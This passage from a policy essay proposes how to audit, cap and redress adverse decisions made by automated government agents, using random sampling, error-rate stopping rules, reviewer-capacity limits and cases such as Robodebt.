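These requirements should depend on the amount at stake and on whether anyone can undo the action. A shop that refuses an €80 refund does not need to meet all of them. Shi and DiFranzo contrast a mistaken change to an online shopping cart, which is easy to reverse, with a non-refundable ticket bought by mistake, for which the customer may need compensation.

| Effect of the action | Example | Before the agent acts | During a dispute |
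|---|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible | Refusing an €80 refund | Ordinary testing | A person replies within two weeks |
| Serious but reversible | Stopping rent support | A month's notice or an official's check | The payments continue |
| Hard to reverse | Forcing the sale of a home | An official decides, after an independent appeal if the person wants one | The sale waits |

An official's approval is most useful immediately before a step that is hard to reverse. An official who reviews 200 files in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If only ten of those files involved such a step and she could leave the rest to other checks, she would have 42 minutes for each of the ten.

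Stewart instead scales his proposed testing rights by field, with employment, housing and credit in the top tier, insurance and education in the second, and advertising in the third. This is simple to administer, but an insurer's refusal to pay for surgery can do far more harm than a shop's refusal of €200 in credit. A deployer should therefore sort actions by their effect, and let a person show that the effect on her is unusually severe. Even the smallest actions should require the record and a way to reach a person, because otherwise the deployer might never discover that it had underestimated the harm.

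### Measuring errors that nobody contests

In the hypothetical agency described earlier, people appealed 590 of the 100,000 adverse decisions and won 70 of those appeals. Nobody has checked the other 99,410 decisions. Suppose an auditor draws 400 of them at random, contacts the people affected, and works out from the evidence what each decision should have been.

If about 2 per cent of the decisions are wrong, she will find about 8 errors. Another sample of 400 might have contained 5 or 12, so she should report a range. The usual 95 per cent range for 8 errors in 400 is roughly 1 to 4 per cent, or 1,000 to 4,000 wrong decisions a year. The 70 successful appeals therefore corrected between 2 and 7 per cent of the errors. A sample of 400 gives a wide range, but it is large enough to detect a disastrous error rate, such as 20 per cent, which would produce about 80 errors.

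People who don't answer the auditor are a more serious problem than the size of the sample. Suppose she reaches 300 of the 400 and finds 6 errors. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 1.5 per cent, if every decision about the other 100 people was right, to 26.5 per cent, if every one was wrong. She can ask employers or banks about the missing cases instead of treating silence as agreement, and she should publish how many remain unresolved.

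The auditor should also check whether the errors have anything in common. Suppose one refused tenant in 20 pays child maintenance, and the city was wrong to refuse 40 per cent of those tenants but right to refuse everyone else. The overall error rate would be only 2 per cent, but a sample of 400 refusals would include about 20 tenants who pay maintenance, and all of the 8 or so errors would be among them.

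Appeals can help find such groups between samples. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, test whether a group makes up a larger share of reports of harm than of the people who use a system. But a group's share of reports may also be larger because its members report more readily. Suppose tenants who pay maintenance are 5 per cent of those refused but 15 per cent of those who appeal, three times their share. If they file at most twice as many appeals per wrong refusal as tenants in general, then their refusals are wrong at least 1.5 times as often as the average. In data on mortgages and vaccine side effects, the method detected groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the original data.

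The assumption about "at most twice" has to come from a source other than appeals, such as a random sample. A suspicion is enough to start searching for similar cases, though. After the first maintenance payer wins, the city should look at the others without waiting for a statistical result.

### When the agent has to stop

If the agency promises to stop the agent when 5 per cent of its adverse decisions are wrong, it must also say what happens when a sample doesn't settle whether the error rate is above or below that limit. It could require the deployer to show that the rate is below 5 per cent, and stop the agent unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies below the limit. With a sample of 400 decisions, the agent would then continue only if the auditor found 11 errors or fewer. Alternatively, the agency could let the agent continue until the auditor shows that the rate is above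 5 per cent, which would take at least 30 errors in a sample of the same size.

| True error rate | Chance of continuing if the deployer must show the rate is below 5% | Chance of continuing if the auditor must show it is above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |
| 7% | Under 0.1% | About 62% |

The second version would usually leave an agent running when 7 per cent of its decisions were wrong. The first fits better with the rule that a deployer must prove its case, but it will sometimes stop an agent that is well within the limit. If the agency takes a sample every quarter, an agent with a steady 2 per cent error rate has a 37 per cent chance of at least one needless stop in a year. With samples of 1,000, the chance falls well below 1 per cent, but the agency would need 4,000 checks a year. The agency could also respond to a doubtful sample by holding back new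 adverse decisions while the auditor examines more files. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the overall risk of a false alarm however often someone looks at the data.

The 5 per cent is only an example. A sensible starting point is the error rate of the officials the agent replaces, measured in the same way. Landau and colleagues propose a similar principle for trials, that nobody in the test group should end up worse off than under the old system. But if the officials were careless, matching their error rate would be too low a standard.

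For the most serious actions, auditing a sample of decisions can't provide enough assurance at a reasonable cost. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors. This is another reason for a person to decide whether to force the sale of a home.

The error limit should not apply to a rule that a tribunal has found unlawful. The deployer should immediately stop using that rule for everyone, even if the latest sample looked good. If it thinks the tribunal is wrong, it can appeal openly and suspend collection in the meantime.

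Stopping the agent should mean stopping its adverse decisions, and it can continue to approve claims while officials decide the rest. If the city switched it off completely, tenants whom the agent would have approved would also wait for their money. Landau and colleagues recommend an "off-ramp", a way to stop using an automated system that turns out not to be contestable enough, and warn that this is hard once an agency has spent heavily on development. It is harder still if the agency has dismissed everyone who knows how to do the work. An outsider can test the off-ramp by asking the agency to run without the agent for a day.

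### Reviewer capacity as a limit on decisions

An agent could produce 100,000 refusals in a night, but reviewers would still need hours for each appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that Australia's former administrative appeals tribunal fell behind on cases from the Department of Home Affairs, most of them about visas. In the eleven months to May 2024, it received 26,915 of these cases and finished 22,049, with another 59,949 waiting. At that pace, it would have needed two and a half years to clear the backlog, even with no new appeals.

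The number of adverse decisions should therefore depend on how many appeals the reviewers can handle. But simply dividing their capacity by the share of people who appeal would let an agency make more adverse decisions by hiding its appeal form. If the reviewers can decide 1,000 appeals a year and 0.59 per cent of people appeal, as in the hypothetical agency, the agent may make about 169,000 adverse decisions a year. If the agency makes it easier to appeal and the share rises to 5.3 per cent, the limit drops to about 18,900, about a ninth as many.

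The limit should instead use either the share who appeal or the highest plausible error rate, whichever is larger:

$$D_{\max} = \frac{R}{\max(a,\,e)}$$

Here $R$ is the number of appeals that reviewers can decide in a year, $a$ is the share of people who appeal, and $e$ is the upper end of the range from the random sample. With $e$ at 4 per cent, the agency that hides its form may make only 25,000 adverse decisions, so it gains much less from hiding the form. It could also raise the limit by making fewer errors or measuring them more precisely.

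A limit on waiting times would be a useful second check, because outsiders can easily monitor it. If reviewers decide 1,000 appeals a year and promise an answer within 90 days, they can have at most about 250 cases waiting. When the queue exceeds that, the agent should stop making adverse decisions until the reviewers catch up.

### How much to set aside for redress

The agency can use the same sample to set the size of its reserve. Suppose a wrong decision costs the person affected €500 on average, and the agency pays a further €200 for the inconvenience. With up to 4,000 wrong decisions a year, it should set aside €2.8 million. If it checked 1,000 decisions and found 20 errors, the upper estimate would fall to about 3.1 per cent and the reserve to about €2.2 million. At €100 a check, the extra 600 checks would cost €60,000 and reduce the reserve by about €600,000, so the agency has a financial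 reason to measure its error rate more precisely.

A company should hold the reserve separately or buy insurance, because it might be insolvent by the time it has to pay, whereas a government can usually find the money later. Both should also decide in advance how a payment affects tax and benefits. Australia did not do this for Robodebt, and in September 2026 its parliament passed a separate bill to exempt the new settlement payments from certain rules, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliamentary business.

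### How published designs compare

Most published designs focus on individual challenges. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) turns an appeal into a formal exchange of arguments, which a side loses when it runs out of strong enough arguments. The city first asserts that it should refuse the tenant. If she objects, it has to give a reason, such as an income over €2,000. If she disputes the reason, it has to show what the reason is based on.

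This makes the deployer justify its decision and records where the two sides disagree. A person can still challenge a factual error, but the design generally gives most weight to arguments based on the data that the system read. That is a poor starting point after Horizon and Robodebt, where the data on file needed proof. A letter from the tenant's former employer should outweigh an old payroll entry.

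Moreira and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1, which a deployer calculates from a questionnaire about eight properties of its own system, including explanations, access to appeals, protection against retaliation, and audits. The questionnaire would be a useful checklist for designers, but the score does not measure the share of wrong decisions that appeals correct. Robodebt's operators could have claimed full marks for an understandable model, because income averaging is simple, and for open access, because anyone with a debt could appeal.

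Abiri's test is shorter and harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. An affected person must be able to see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense by publicly stated standards. A deployer could pass this test for everyone who appeals and still leave the same error in place for thousands who don't. Abiri separately recommends periodic reviews of recurring problems and public statements about how appeals have changed policy. The similar-case search adds a duty to go back to the people the old policy harmed.

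In July 2026, the Australian government listed a framework for automated decisions among its AI considerations, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General is to lead the work. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill that September. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require federal agencies to assess risks in advance, notify people, give meaningful explanations, and let a person override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register and give the ombudsman power to audit. These provisions would cover much of the first half of the table for government agencies, but the summary mentions neither a duty to reopen similar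 cases nor an error level at which an agency must stop.

### Cost and delay

For small decisions, the whole package can cost more than the errors. Suppose the hypothetical agency pays for 4,000 sample checks at €100 each and, once it has made appeals easier, 5,300 reviews at €300 each. The total is about €2 million a year, or €20 for each adverse decision. If 2 per cent of those decisions are wrong by €500 each, people lose €1 million a year, and the package would recover only part of that. The agency should use a lighter version, or stop pursuing amounts too small to justify the cost of fair treatment.

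But the agency knows that the error rate is 2 per cent only because somebody measured it. If 20 per cent of decisions were wrong, people would lose €10 million a year. A quarterly sample would let the agency stop the agent after about 5,000 wrong decisions instead of 20,000, saving people about €7.5 million. Such error rates are possible, since Michigan's agency later reversed 70 per cent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Much of the package's value is therefore as insurance against a failure that the deployer does not expect.

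Some of the cost would also replace what agencies already spend on explaining decisions after people appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that a fair number of citizenship applicants dropped their tribunal cases once officials explained the refusal in more detail. An agency that gave everyone this explanation at the start would probably face fewer appeals. But some of those applicants may have given up a good case, so a fall in appeals is welcome only if random samples of decisions show that errors have not risen.

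Delay is a weaker objection, because the package does not slow approvals. An agent can grant rent support within seconds but must wait before taking it away.

### Gaming by both sides

Claimants could send thousands of AI-written appeals. Landau and colleagues call for research into this kind of "out-of-control" contestation, and also suggest treating a high rate of challenges as a sign of a possible flaw. If the number of appeals alone could stop an agent, an organised campaign could shut down even an accurate one. A surge of appeals should therefore lead to an investigation, and only the results of a random sample or an adverse ruling should stop the agent.

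Deployers have more to gain from gaming and more ways to do it. Targets can encourage gaming even in a well-run agency. The Commonwealth Ombudsman praises Comcare, which handles workers' compensation claims, for a strategy that helped cut its open tribunal cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years. One of Comcare's targets is to increase the proportion of cases with a successful outcome, which an agency could do just by settling its weakest cases.

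Random samples are vulnerable too if the deployer chooses the files or employs lenient checkers. An outside body should draw the sample and secretly add some decisions that it knows to be wrong. Suppose it adds 20 and the checkers notice only 12. They are probably missing about 40 per cent of the real errors too, so if they found 8 real errors, the total is probably about 13, which would be enough to stop the agent under the stricter rule.

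### Appeals as an excuse for a weak system

Before launching Robodebt, officials took comfort in the fact that people could appeal, and a longer list of safeguards might reassure the next deployer even more. The error limit should therefore apply to the agent's decisions before any are corrected on appeal, so that a deployer cannot use a good appeals process to make an error-prone agent look acceptable.

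The agent should also pass the test before it can harm anyone. An auditor can work out the right answers for the first 400 adverse decisions before the city sends any letters, so if she finds 12 errors, nobody has lost money. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies begin with systems whose malfunctions cannot hurt people, test the appeals process on realistic cases before launch, and always consider not using automation. Robodebt's 2014 test would have failed this kind of trial because officials lacked fortnightly pay records.

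### Prevention and outside audits

Prevention is usually the cheapest way to reduce the number of wrong decisions. If the hypothetical agency cut its error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, it would spare 1,000 people a year from a wrong decision, whereas making it easier to appeal would correct 280 decisions. Outside audits also cover people who never complain, and the random sample central to this package is itself an audit. A deployer with a small budget should fix known faults and pay for a sample before it builds an elaborate appeals process.

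But the other 1,000 people would still have a wrong decision. Pi and Proctor argue that even the strictest prevention leaves some harm, and that collecting reports of harm doesn't help the people who suffered it unless someone has to provide a remedy. Audits have the same limitation. As Stewart points out, a job applicant can't use an average disparity of 3 per cent to show that an employer wrongly rejected her. The tenant with the outdated payroll record can show that she was wrongly refused, if somebody has to look at her evidence.
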